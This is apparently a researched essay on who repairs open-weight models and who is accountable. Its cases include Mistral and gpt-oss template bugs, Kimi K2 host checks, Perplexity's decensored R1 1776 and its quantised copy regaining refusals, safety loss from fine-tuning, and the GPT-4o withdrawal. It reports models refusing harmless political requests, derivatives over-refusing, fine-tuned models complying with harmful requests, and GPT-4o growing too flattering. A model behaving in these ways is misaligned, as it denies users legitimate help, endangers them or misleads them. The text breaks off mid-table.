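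A more recent case is Mistral Medium 3.5, which the French company Mistral AI released in spring 2026. It has 128 billion weights and can take in about 260,000 tokens at once. To reach that length, Mistral extended a system for tracking word positions that originally covered 4,096 tokens. One setting for this extension was 1 when it should have been 0, and the model's long answers broke down.

Daniel Han (danielhanchen, 2026) published a detailed diagnosis in *mistral3*. He ran the model in three programs and asked it each time for a simple computer game. In vLLM, an open-source program for running models on servers, the model finished normally after 1,496 tokens. In the other two, it began to repeat itself after about 1,000. The output from vLLM and one of the other programs matched for 13 tokens and differed at the 14th, where the model had two likely candidates. Han ruled out the tokenizer,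 the template and several other possible causes.

He also checked the converted copy's settings against Mistral's official file. They matched, so he ruled them out and suspected imprecise arithmetic instead. But the official file contained the same error, so the comparison couldn't reveal it.

Unsloth says it worked with Mistral to correct the setting. Mistral AI's model card, *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B*, confirms the error and its effect on long texts but does not identify who found it. According to the file list in Mistral AI's *Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B* repository, the company corrected the file about two days after uploading the model. The file is under 2 kilobytes in a repository of 267 gigabytes.

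### Copies made before a fix

A correction in the model maker's repository reaches only people who download the files afterwards. Many home users instead run a GGUF, a single file containing the model's weights, settings and template. Whoever creates a GGUF normally copies the model maker's settings into it, including any wrong ones. Mistral AI warned that GGUFs made from its earlier settings had the same fault, and a pinned notice in its Hugging Face repository covers what the fix means for converted, quantised and fine-tuned copies.

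Whether a copy of a model gets fixed depends on the person who uploaded it. In *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B MLX 4bit*, froggeric (2026) recorded applying the fix on 2 May. In *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B GGUF*, RecViking deleted and replaced two earlier files and warned that faulty copies from other people might still be in circulation. The discussion *Unsloth Tokenizer Bug Fizes* concerns a copy of Phi-4 altered to refuse fewer requests. Its owner applied the fixes only after a user asked, and admitted not having had a chance to verify them.

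A user can start by comparing the date of a copy with the date of the maker's correction, but this isn't conclusive because someone may have made a new copy from old files. RecViking gives a better test for Mistral GGUFs. The setting "yarn_log_multiplier" should be 0, and a value of 1 means that the copy is faulty. RecViking corrected the source file by editing that value in place, and a technically confident user could probably do the same instead of downloading 70 gigabytes again. With Phi-4, a user can ask for the capital of France and see whether the answer stops.

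Fine-tuned copies are harder to fix. If someone fine-tuned Phi-4 with the faulty padding, the model may not have learned when to stop. Correcting the settings file won't fix this, because the problem is in the model's weights.

Repaired copies of a model can also differ from each other. In the discussion *Chat template differs from OpenAI's. Is it expected?*, a user found that Unsloth's version of gpt-oss laid out conversations differently from OpenAI's. Unsloth's layout also differed between the two sizes of the model, while OpenAI's was the same for both. Another developer took Unsloth's template, added more fixes and published the result as *GPT-OSS Improved Chat Template*. A newcomer can now choose among at least three templates that all look official enough.

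### One model on many hosts

Several companies may offer the same open-weight model under the same name at different prices. Customers can't inspect the files and tend to assume they are buying the same thing.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI found large differences between hosts of its Kimi K2 models. Programmers often use these models for tool calls, in which the model sends another program an instruction, such as to run a search. The instruction must follow a set format or the program can't read it. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* (2025) sent 4,000 requests to each host and compared the responses with those from Moonshot's own service.

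The test measured whether each host's model called a tool on the same occasions as Moonshot's. Precision is the share of the host's calls that Moonshot's service also made, and recall is the share of Moonshot's calls that the host also made. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect score is unrealistic because the model's output is partly random. When Moonshot tested its own service repeatedly, it averaged 84%, so it accepted anything above 80%. It also counted how many of the calls had the correct format. These are some of the results for one version, Kimi K2 0905, in November 2025:

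| Host or software | F1 score | Tool calls | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Baseline | 1,274 | 100% |
| Fireworks | At least 80% | 1,453 | 100% |
| Chutes | At least 80% | 1,271 | 96.7% |
| vLLM | At least 80% | 1,325 | 76.0% |
| Together | At least 80% | 1,266 | 72.0% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 84.5% |

On Together, 355 of the model's 1,266 tool calls were unusable. On Nebius, the model called tools about half as often as on Moonshot's service. A host's result for one model is also a poor predictor of its result for another. DeepInfra had a perfect format score for this version but only 86.9% for another, Kimi K2 Thinking. That model made 3,657 calls on Chutes and 1,958 on Moonshot's service.

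The table doesn't explain why any particular host did badly. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many odd benchmark results to wrong settings for how randomly the model picks each token. The company's checks also include a long mathematics test, because short tests can miss damage from quantisation. The full set of checks took about 15 hours on two servers with eight high-end processors each, far more time and hardware than an ordinary customer would use to choose a host.

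The vLLM article *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how such failures arise. In it, an engineer reports getting 218 successful tool calls from Kimi K2 on vLLM, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's service. Most of the failures occurred because the prompt didn't open the assistant's turn, the opposite of Phi-4's template fault, so the model continued the conversation in plain text. Kimi's template could add the opening, but only when instructed in a form that vLLM discards for security reasons. The engineer found this by building the prompt separately and sending it directly to the model, which eliminated most of the failures.

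The template also mishandled empty messages, and vLLM rejected tool calls whose labels differed slightly from the expected format. After Moonshot updated its template, successful calls rose to about 1,000. More than 300 calls still failed, often because the model called tools it had not been given. Moonshot's own service has a component that blocks such calls, but vLLM had no equivalent.

That makes Moonshot's comparison slightly unfair to its competitors. Some hosts with poor format scores may have been running the weights faithfully, without a safeguard that Moonshot added to its own service. Moonshot also sells access to Kimi and treats its own responses as correct. But it published half of the test requests and the program for running them, so a host that disputes its score can rerun the test. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* also offers the check in a separate evaluation tool.

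### A bad template, a bad host or a missing fix

If a company's assistant gives a customer a wrong answer because of a fault in the model maker's template, the maker is mainly responsible, since it introduced the error and knows best which layout it used in training. Blame for the Kimi failures on vLLM is harder to assign. Moonshot's template worked on its own service, and vLLM had a sensible reason to discard unknown instructions. Either group could have tested the combination, but a host that charges for it has the strongest duty to do so.

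When a host configures a model badly, the host is more clearly accountable, because it chose the settings and earns money from the result, and its customers can't see or change them. A developer who builds a product on that host still has to test the product, but shouldn't have to diagnose the host's server. After Moonshot published its results and its advice to hosts, hosts could no longer say they didn't know about the problem.

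Responsibility for a missing fix depends on who knew about it. By September 2026, OpenAI's repository for the smaller gpt-oss model contained a proposal to remove one item from the template when a request involves no tools. In the contributor's tests, accuracy on one set of questions rose from 3.1% to 41.4%, but the score for correctly refraining from calling a tool fell from 99.9% to 93.8%. OpenAI shouldn't merge every plausible proposal, as the Phi-4 stop token shows, but it owes users an answer to one with results like these, because it can judge the side effects better than they can.

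The owner of a derived copy has a similar duty once the maker announces a fix, though a home user who never saw the announcement is hardly to blame. Many copies list their base model in a machine-readable field, which model-sharing sites could use to warn everyone who downloads a copy older than the fix.

### Why outsiders are good at these repairs

These cases are good evidence for decentralised repair, and none of them would have been possible with a closed model. The Han brothers, the vLLM engineer and the person who found the Phi-4 stopping fault all described failures that others could reproduce. Their fixes were mostly a few lines long, so a reviewer could read the whole change. Fixes that the maker accepted also reached later users who had never heard of the repairer.

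Outsiders still needed the makers. The OpenAI employee knew that the guide was wrong and the template was right, and Moonshot's engineers could explain why Kimi produced malformed labels. Outsiders tested more than the makers had alone, and across more combinations of software.

Most of these faults also had a correct fix, because the maker had trained the model on a specific layout and a repairer could check the files against it. Someone who retrains a model because they dislike its values has no such reference.

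## Retrained copies meant to correct a model's behaviour

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters that came close to the leading American reasoning models at a much lower cost. R1 refused to explain what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. The following month Perplexity, an American AI search company, released a copy it had fine-tuned to remove this censorship, named R1 1776 after the year of the Declaration of Independence.

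*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes two layers of censorship in DeepSeek's own app. DeepSeek trained R1 under constraints set by the Chinese state, and it also runs filters on its servers that interrupt or overwrite answers on sensitive subjects. Anyone who downloads the weights avoids the filters but not the effects of the training, so correcting a settings file would not have been enough. The paper concludes that the censorship is built into the model but not permanent, and that further training can remove a good deal of it.

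### What Perplexity changed

DeepLearning.AI's *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describes how Perplexity retrained R1. Human experts listed about 300 topics that China censors. Perplexity built a classifier to recognise text about those topics in several languages, used it to select 40,000 prompts, and removed any that contained personal information. It then produced a factual answer to each prompt, with reasoning in R1's usual style, and trained R1 on the results. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* notes that the company did not disclose where the answers came from.

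Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes a test on a separate multilingual set of over 1,000 questions. Human annotators and AI judges assessed how likely a model was to evade a question or give a sanitised answer. They rated none of R1 1776's answers as censored, compared with about 85% of the original model's, about 5% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and none of GPT-4o's. The questions covered subjects that China censors and that an American company has little reason to avoid, so the low scores for Claude and GPT-4o are less impressive than they look.

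The retraining seemed to reduce the model's ability very little. R1 1776 scored 79.8% on a hard school mathematics competition, compared with 80.96% for the original, and the other published scores differed by a few tenths of a point.

Perplexity also trained a smaller model to imitate the larger one, a method called distillation. It is based on Meta's Llama and has about 70 billion weights. According to Perplexity's *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B*, it had a censorship score of 0.2, compared with 80.53 for DeepSeek's equivalent model, again with hardly any difference in mathematics or general knowledge.

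Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, the documentation for a rival retrained copy of R1, reports a "significant regression" in R1 1776 on a test of mathematical reasoning in Chinese. Perplexity's tests had not found one. Microsoft had a product to promote, but anyone with enough hardware can check the claim. If the claim is right, some speakers of Chinese, the language of the censored material, got a model that was worse at mathematics.

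### Refusals return in a compressed copy

A fixed set of questions can reveal refusals only on the subjects it includes. To find others, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) built the crawler described in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*. It gets a model to name subjects that the model treats as sensitive and uses each one to find more. It then asks the model for help with every subject found, and counts a subject as refused if the model turns down at least half of the requests about it.

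The first test of the crawler used Tulu 3, whose safety training data is public, so the results could be checked against the subjects the model had learned to refuse. The crawler found 83% of those 36 subjects, while asking the model for a list found 77%. The crawler was much more useful on DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter model, where asking for a list had not revealed the politically sensitive subjects.

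The researchers then ran it on Perplexity's 70-billion-weight model as published, with each weight stored in 16 bits, and on an 8-bit quantised copy. The 8-bit copy refused ten groups of subjects, and the 16-bit version refused none. When asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 16-bit version described the protests, while the 8-bit copy responded with an apology and a refusal. The 8-bit copy also skipped its reasoning, as DeepSeek's model had in 96% of the refusals the researchers examined.

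Perplexity's customers were getting the censored version. The researchers saw similar refusals in the company's official API, and a Perplexity engineer confirmed that the API ran the quantised model, although the company had evaluated the unquantised one during development. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

Rager and colleagues present this partly as evidence that crawling works better than fixed tests. That seems only half right, because Perplexity might well have caught the fault by putting its own thousand questions to the model it was selling. Those questions had not obviously misled it about the unquantised model it did test, which also passed the crawler's test on those ten groups.

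The audit does not establish why rounding brought the refusals back. Plausibly, fine-tuning had moved many weights only slightly. Suppose, to simplify, that retraining changes a weight from 0.0412 to 0.0418, and the compressed file can store only multiples of 0.005. Both values become 0.040, and this part of the repair disappears. But a model has billions of weights, and many of the changes would survive rounding, so it is surprising that 8-bit compression, which is fairly mild, undid so much.

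The result also concerns the smaller model, as Rager and colleagues did not audit the full R1 1776. One bad quantised copy does not show that every other one has the same fault.

### Who answers for the returning refusals

Perplexity is mainly responsible for the errors in its API because it promised an uncensored model, chose to compress it and already had a test that could have exposed the problem. DeepSeek put the refusals into the original model, but it had not promised anyone an uncensored one and had no say in how Perplexity ran its copy. Perplexity's customers could see a refusal but not the precision of the model's weights. Outside researchers found the errors, though Perplexity deserves credit for explaining and correcting them.

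Responsibility is harder to assign for downloaded copies. Hugging Face lists 18 quantised versions of the 70-billion-weight model. LM Studio, a company that makes software for running models at home, features one of them on its page *r1 1776 distill llama 70b*. A volunteer known as bartowski quantised it, and the page repeats the description of Perplexity's model as uncensored. Rager and colleagues did not test this file, which may work well. If it doesn't, a user who gets a refusal could reasonably suspect Meta, DeepSeek, Perplexity, bartowski or LM Studio.

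Perplexity can't test every copy that strangers make. Anyone who advertises a compressed copy as uncensored should at least test it on some sensitive questions first, because the tests supporting that claim were run on a different file. Developers can make this much easier by publishing their tests with the weights, as Moonshot did with half of the requests it used to compare hosts of Kimi.

### Who decides which political behaviour is a fault

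Perplexity saw R1's silence as a fault, but DeepSeek was operating under Chinese rules. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* explains that these rules require models to uphold "Core Socialist Values".

An auditor can avoid choosing a standard by measuring how far a model's answers differ from those of other models. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China, divided into ten categories. R1's answers deviated more than those of the comparison models in every category. But most of the comparison models came from Western companies, and Eastern ones could have given a different result, as the paper acknowledges. The method can show that a model is unusual, but most models may share a bias, in which case an unbiased one would stand out. The version of R1 on Amazon's cloud service did not stand out, so an auditor's conclusions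 about R1's politics also depend on which host's version is tested.

American models also avoid politics. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that both R1 and Meta's Llama 3.1 refused political requests that had negligible malicious intent. Perplexity's list of 300 topics could have revealed such refusals only on topics that China censors.

R1 1776 got a mixed reception. In *Report*, a complaint on the model's Hugging Face page, the user c0rnP1ex accused Perplexity of political bias and anti-China propaganda. In *Thank you, Perplexity 感谢你,Perplexity*, a user replied to similar criticism that Perplexity had made a separate model and left the original alone, so nobody had lost anything. Another commenter wrote in Chinese that Perplexity should publish its fine-tuning data before it talked about freedom. Jefeng, an admirer of the model, also asked for the data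 to be released in *Are you considering open-sourcing the training data?*

They were right to ask for the 40,000 questions and answers. Readers can't tell from the weights alone whether Perplexity replaced silence with a fair account or with its own slant, and the data would make that much easier to judge. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) regards true political neutrality as impossible, and argues that makers in general should instead document what is in their training data so that others can trace a model's behaviour back to it.

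Some of R1's behaviour was nevertheless a fault by almost any reader's standard. Someone who asks what happened in 1989 and gets only an apology learns nothing about it, whatever their politics. But people who agree on the facts about Taiwan can still disagree about its status. A repairer can fairly claim to have corrected the model's failure to answer about 1989, but one that changes its answer on Taiwan has chosen a position, or a way of presenting several, and should say so.

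Refusals are also the easiest kind of censorship to count. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) distinguishes hard censorship, in which a model refuses to answer, from soft censorship, in which it answers but leaves out critical facts. Perplexity's judges looked for evasive and sanitised answers as well as refusals, but the crawler checked only for refusals, so a compressed copy that gave a bland and incomplete account of Tiananmen Square would have passed.

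### A second repair by Microsoft

Microsoft also retrained R1, but with different training data. *Introducing MAI-DS-R1* (Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes using about 350,000 examples concerning blocked topics, nearly nine times as many as Perplexity used, and another 110,000 about safety and about requests that a model should decline. In Microsoft's test of 3,300 prompts in 11 languages, its model answered 99.3% and Perplexity's R1 1776 answered 99.1%.

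The two repairs differed more in quality. An AI judge gave Microsoft's answers a satisfaction score 1.3 times as high as R1 1776's, and Hassan and colleagues thought that R1 1776's factual but formulaic answers sometimes missed the question. On 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test, Microsoft's model produced harmful content less than half as often as either R1 or R1 1776. Microsoft was testing its own product against a competitor's, but the size of the difference in harmful content is still believable because Microsoft trained its model to produce less of it, while Perplexity's published aim was only to remove censorship.

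Microsoft also warns that the model may produce politically sensitive content that conflicts with local law, and leaves compliance to whoever operates it. This is partly sensible, because an answer about Tiananmen Square that counts as a correction in one country may be an offence in another. But it also makes operators responsible for the effects of 350,000 examples they had no part in selecting.

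### Harmless training can weaken safeguards

The 110,000 safety examples guarded against a known problem, that fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken a model's safety training. In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary collections of instructions and answers, including Alpaca and Dolly. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories and had GPT-4 score the replies. The fine-tuning unintentionally made the models less safe, though the decline was smaller than after training on harmful examples. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a school that fine-tunes a model as a tutor, trusts its original safety training and never finds out that the tutoring data has weakened it.

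Both models are now very old, but later experiments have found the same effect in newer ones and shown how difficult it is to measure. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model with 1 billion weights and a Mistral model with 7 billion. They used 14,624 examples each from Alpaca and Dolly, excluding safety-related questions, and made five passes through the data. They repeated every run with five random seeds, which are arbitrary numbers that set the random choices in training. With some additional runs, this produced 150 saved models. They scored each model by the share of 440 unsafe requests it fulfilled.

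Fine-tuning raised that share substantially in every case, but the results varied when only the seed changed. In the most extreme example, a Llama model trained on Dolly for four passes fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. The same fine-tuned model could also score noticeably differently when the researchers repeated the test. A volunteer who trains one copy and tests it once could therefore report an improvement or a decline that is mostly due to chance.

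Fraser and colleagues also trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions. Its safety fell much less, and after one pass through Dolly it improved slightly. The new content therefore seems to cause most of the loss in safety, with little coming from the training process itself. But people usually fine-tune a model to teach it new content, and training a censored model on its own answers would do little to remove its censorship.

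The number of requests a model fulfills is also an imperfect measure of harm. When the researchers measured the toxicity of answers to requests for hate speech, the Mistral model's answers became markedly more toxic after training. The Llama model fulfilled more requests, but the average toxicity of its answers changed much less. All of these tests were in English and used small models.

Safety doesn't necessarily decline at a steady rate during retraining. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model with 8 billion weights, on 5,000 harmless examples from the Dolly dataset. Throughout training, they compared the direction in which the weights moved with the directions produced by deliberately safe and deliberately harmful training. The weights drifted consistently in the harmful direction. The safety score, assigned by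 another model, at first fell only from about 5.0 to 4.0, then dropped below 1.0 even though the drift had slowed. A repairer who checked an early version and found it nearly as safe as the original could be badly wrong about the final one.

### More willing to comply

*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence against the idea that fine-tuned models answer harmful requests because they can no longer tell them from harmless ones. The researchers studied the activations of the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3. Activations are the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it processes text. From examples, the researchers derived one direction in these numbers that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and another that separates complying from refusing.

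The two directions were almost independent in the model's middle layers. After harmless fine-tuning, harmful and harmless prompts remained clearly separate, but the activations had shifted considerably towards compliance. In this limited sense, the model still recognised harm but was more inclined to comply. This explains how a retrained copy can answer sensibly when asked whether a request is harmful, then fulfil the request anyway.

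*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) showed that training a model to answer harmless requests it had previously refused can, under some conditions, weaken its refusal of harmful ones. This is a concern for repairs like R1 1776, whose purpose is to make a model answer questions that it used to refuse. The result does not establish that this happened to R1 1776. In the audit by Rager and colleagues, the models differed strongly on politics but behaved similarly on subjects connected with illegal activity. Still, anyone who retrains a model to remove some refusals should test afterwards whether it still refuses harmful requests.

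### Fine-tuned models from Hugging Face

In most of these experiments, researchers fine-tuned the models themselves. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, instead tested models that other people had published. They surveyed text models on Hugging Face with 1 to 2 billion weights and picked four widely modified originals, which had about 2,700 listed derivatives. A keyword filter reduced these to about 1,300. A language model then checked how well each one's documentation described its task, method, data and safety, and the researchers hand-picked a varied set from the best documented.

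The main results cover 14 models, including the originals, in two families, one from Llama and one from Qwen. The results draw on 12,538 prompts from 15 public tests. The scores below show the change, in percentage points, from Meta's instruction-trained Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights. A negative number is worse in every column. "Harmless requests" measures how often a model accepts requests it has no good reason to refuse.

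| Model | Safety | Cyber misuse | Harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −17.5 | −34.5 | +3.5 | −13.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 | −8.7 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 | −12.0 |
| Abliterated | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| code-instruct | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
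| CyberXP_Agent | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 | −9.9 |
| Mean of all eight | −4.9 | −4.8 | +2.6 | −9.5 |

The first row is Meta's model from before the instruction training, so no outside repairer damaged it, but Han and Takahashi count it as one of the eight. Without it, the average safety loss falls from 4.9 points to 3.1, and the loss on cyber misuse falls from 4.8 points to 0.6. Most of the remaining loss on cyber misuse comes from a single model, Aegis-SFT-DPO, and two others improved by more than ten points. The loss of general ability hardly changes, at 9.0 points. In this small group, fine-tuning reduced general ability more consistently than it reduced safety.

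Qwen's derivatives, by contrast, showed no drop in average safety score but refused more harmless requests, a fault that a user who knew only the 2023 finding would not have been looking for.

These results can't provide a failure rate for public copies in general. The researchers preferred documented models, and people who document their work may also test it more carefully. They deliberately included some unsafe models, such as ones whose creators had removed refusals, which raises the average failure rate. They didn't weight the results by downloads, so an obscure copy counts as much as a popular one. They added only five models with 8 billion weights and five with 27 billion, far too few to represent the site. The study is good evidence that public copies vary widely, and that a buyer shouldn't assume a copy has the same safety scores as its original.

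### Who answers for accidental damage

A fine-tuner who weakens a safeguard by accident has still introduced the error. How much blame they deserve depends largely on what they could have known. Researchers have warned about this since 2023, so a company that sells a fine-tuned model has little excuse for not testing it. A hobbyist who publishes a model for writing better recipes may never have heard of the problem. The maker knows more about how fragile its safety training is, and should tell people who fine-tune the model which tests to repeat. Neither can expect the person who receives a dangerous answer to notice that the original would have refused. (European law makes the fine-tuner's formal duties depend on the size of the change, which is a poor guide to the size of the damage here.)

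The original maker's safety results can mislead people if they are shown beside a retrained copy, because the results describe different weights. A model-sharing site could require anyone who uploads a retrained copy either to rerun a standard safety test or to state that nobody has done so. The uploader should run the test several times because of the variation that Fraser and colleagues found.

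### Filtering the training data

One remedy is to remove the riskiest examples before training. *DataShield* scores each example by how far it pushes the model's activations towards compliance, and removes those with the highest scores. Ordinary toxicity filters don't help, since the examples contain nothing toxic. Zhang and colleagues tested *DataShield* on two versions of Llama and one of Qwen, using Alpaca and Dolly, and report that it separated high-risk examples from low-risk ones. Open-ended questions with long answers tended to be the riskiest.

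The method used in the Qwen3 experiment scores examples by their effect on the weights. Wang and colleagues found that a simple version of this score favoured examples with short answers, even when they did no more damage than longer ones, so they had to correct for length. Anyone who adopts such a filter should check that it isn't mostly sorting by length.

Even when filtering works, it takes extra computation, and the Qwen3 method first requires training safe and harmful reference versions of the model, which few home users will want to do. Filtering may also remove the examples a repairer needs. Perplexity's 40,000 answers were all meant to make R1 more forthcoming, so a filter that penalises examples for making a model more compliant might have discarded many of them. None of these experiments tested a filter on a decensored model.

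Adding safety examples, as Microsoft did, avoids that conflict. Microsoft used 110,000 of them, about 24% of its training examples. On HarmBench, its model produced less than half as much harmful content as the original, and it still answered nearly all of the blocked questions. But somebody must collect the examples and decide what the model should decline.

### Safety patches applied afterwards

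Someone who downloads a finished copy can't go back and filter its training data. Han and Takahashi address this with a small file that strengthens a model's safeguards without further training. They derive the file once from the original model and can then attach it to many of that model's derivatives. The user can also remove it.

On the Llama models, the patch raised the average safety score by about 8.5 points. The average loss had been 4.9, so the patched models scored higher than the original on safety. The average across all four measures rose by about 2.3 points, or 55% of the overall loss of 4.2. Refusals of harmless requests and general ability hardly changed, which suggests few side effects but also means that the patch left the biggest loss, in general ability, almost untouched.

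The patch did less well on Qwen, where it recovered about 36% of the overall loss. Safety again rose above the original's level, although average safety had never fallen, and the gains came with clearer losses in general ability or in willingness to answer harmless requests. The patch adds refusals, so it is poorly suited to the Qwen models, whose main fault is refusing too much.

Developers of earlier patches reported larger improvements. Han and Takahashi cite SafetyLock, whose developers cut harmful responses from about 60% to under 1%, but on models they had fine-tuned on toxic data themselves. Public models with unknown training are a harder and more realistic test. Still, Han and Takahashi's gain of 8.5 points is about as large as the biggest difference Fraser and colleagues found between seeds. This doesn't invalidate the gain, because the two studies used different tests and Han and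 Takahashi averaged over eight models, but a user who patches one copy can't count on the same improvement.

Han and Takahashi don't claim that the patch resists a determined attacker, and they warn that publishing such files could also help people who want to weaken safeguards. Whoever distributes a patch becomes another repairer and has the same duty to test the combination that users will run.

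A patch also carries over the original maker's judgments about what a model should refuse. This is mostly welcome when the refusals concern weapons or fraud. But a patch derived from DeepSeek's R1 and applied to R1 1776 might restore some of the political refusals that Perplexity had removed, depending on which examples the patch's author used to derive it. The model could then do better on a safety test while censoring more political topics, so the user would need to test for both.

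## Users who rebuilt GPT-4o after OpenAI withdrew it

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 but never published its weights, so nobody outside the company could keep a copy. It was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days, and some people came to treat it as a colleague, a friend or a partner. When OpenAI withdrew it, these users saw the withdrawal as the fault and tried to repair it by getting the model back.

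### Two removals

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, called the removal a big surprise and found many people on Reddit very unhappy about it. Others protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. Chief executive Sam Altman promised them ample notice of any future retirement, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026).

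Subscribers who chose GPT-4o did not always get it, because ChatGPT could switch to another model mid-chat if the conversation became sensitive or emotional, as the head of ChatGPT confirmed in September. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) classifies the ways companies disrupt people's relationships with AI companions, and lists ChatGPT under three of them: an update that made GPT-4o more flattering, this rerouting, and the model's final withdrawal.

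On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. It said that newer models now had the warmth and creative ability people had asked for, that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring it would let the company focus on the models most people used. Fortune (2026) put the 0.1% at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The percentage understates GPT-4o's popularity among those who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers.

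OpenAI did not give safety as a reason for withdrawing GPT-4o, but it had already linked the model to safety problems. In April 2025 it rolled back an update because the model had become too agreeable, and it later named a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" as an advantage of GPT-5.

### What developers could still use

Reports conflict on whether developers lost GPT-4o at the same time as ChatGPT users. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* suggests that they did, but OpenAI said in January that it was making no immediate changes to the API. The reports conflict because developers could choose among several versions. VentureBeat's headline fits only chatgpt-4o-latest, which OpenAI updated to match the version in ChatGPT. The others were snapshots, which are fixed versions named by date.

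OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* and a later OpenAI schedule from November 2026 give these dates:

| Version | Who could use it | End of access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ordinary ChatGPT | Paying subscribers | 13 February 2026 |
| chatgpt-4o-latest | Developers | 17 February 2026 |
| GPT-4o in custom versions of ChatGPT | Business, Enterprise and Edu customers | 3 April 2026 |
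| Snapshot of May 2024 | Developers | 23 October 2026 |
| Snapshots of August and November 2024 | Developers | Due on 14 January 2027 |

Developers can therefore still use two genuine versions of GPT-4o in December 2026, but only for a few more weeks. Copies that customers fine-tuned on OpenAI's platform will shut down with the snapshots they are based on. OpenAI gave three months' notice of the January shutdown, although its policy promises at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. The schedule lists no reason for the shorter notice, and a developer complained about it on OpenAI's forum in October.

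### What the protesters said they had lost

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read and coded every post. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work, and some did both. One person who used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business said losing it without notice was a huge blow.

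Lai also tested whether people who felt deprived of a choice were more likely to protest in terms of rights. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the rest. Grief and betrayal were not significantly more common in the posts about lost choice. Some association between lost choice and rights is expected because complaining about lost choice and claiming a right to choose are close in meaning, even though Lai used separate word lists for them. The rate of rights language was 51.6% in posts with the strongest language about coercion, but there were only 31 of those. The 1,482 posts came from just 381 accounts.

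*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) examines 61,846 original posts in 38 languages by 6,270 accounts, from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu defined categories and had a language model, GPT-4o mini, sort the posts into them. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent. A post could count towards two reasons.

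Accountability was the most common demand. In 46% of the posts that demanded something specific, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility. In 42% they wanted continued access, and in only about 1% they asked for compensation or another remedy for their losses. Alternatives to GPT-4o were the main subject of 2.3% of all the posts that Wu could interpret, so the people who started rebuilding the model may be a small part of the movement, or may discuss that work elsewhere.

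Wu's percentages are provisional. So far, Wu has checked the coding of reasons on 200 posts, using one human and five models, and found moderate to fairly good agreement on the main categories. Wu has not checked the coding of subjects and demands in the same way. A case file that the #Keep4o Community (2026) sent to OpenAI in May shows how uncertain the percentages are. It seems to cover the same collection, with the same number of posts and the same dates, but finds that 18% of posts with a reason complained of failed substitutes, compared with Wu's 28%.

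The case file is an advocacy document that includes a survey of 645 people. According to the campaigners, 95% of respondents with health conditions or disabilities who tried other models said they could not replace GPT-4o, and everyone who tried GPT-5.2 found that it did not meet their accessibility needs. The 100% result reflects who answered more than how well the model worked, because people who had switched happily had little reason to fill in a survey about the impact of losing GPT-4o. The answers are still evidence that some disabled people relied heavily on GPT-4o, and OpenAI could have investigated that reliance before withdrawing the model.

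### Whether the newer models are less caring

Many protesters said that newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this with GPT-4o and two later models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations of ten messages each, on subjects such as grief, suicidal thoughts and romantic attachment to an AI. Each model went through every conversation five times, which produced 2,100 replies. Another language model then scored each reply from 1 to 10 on several measures. These were the main averages:

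| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
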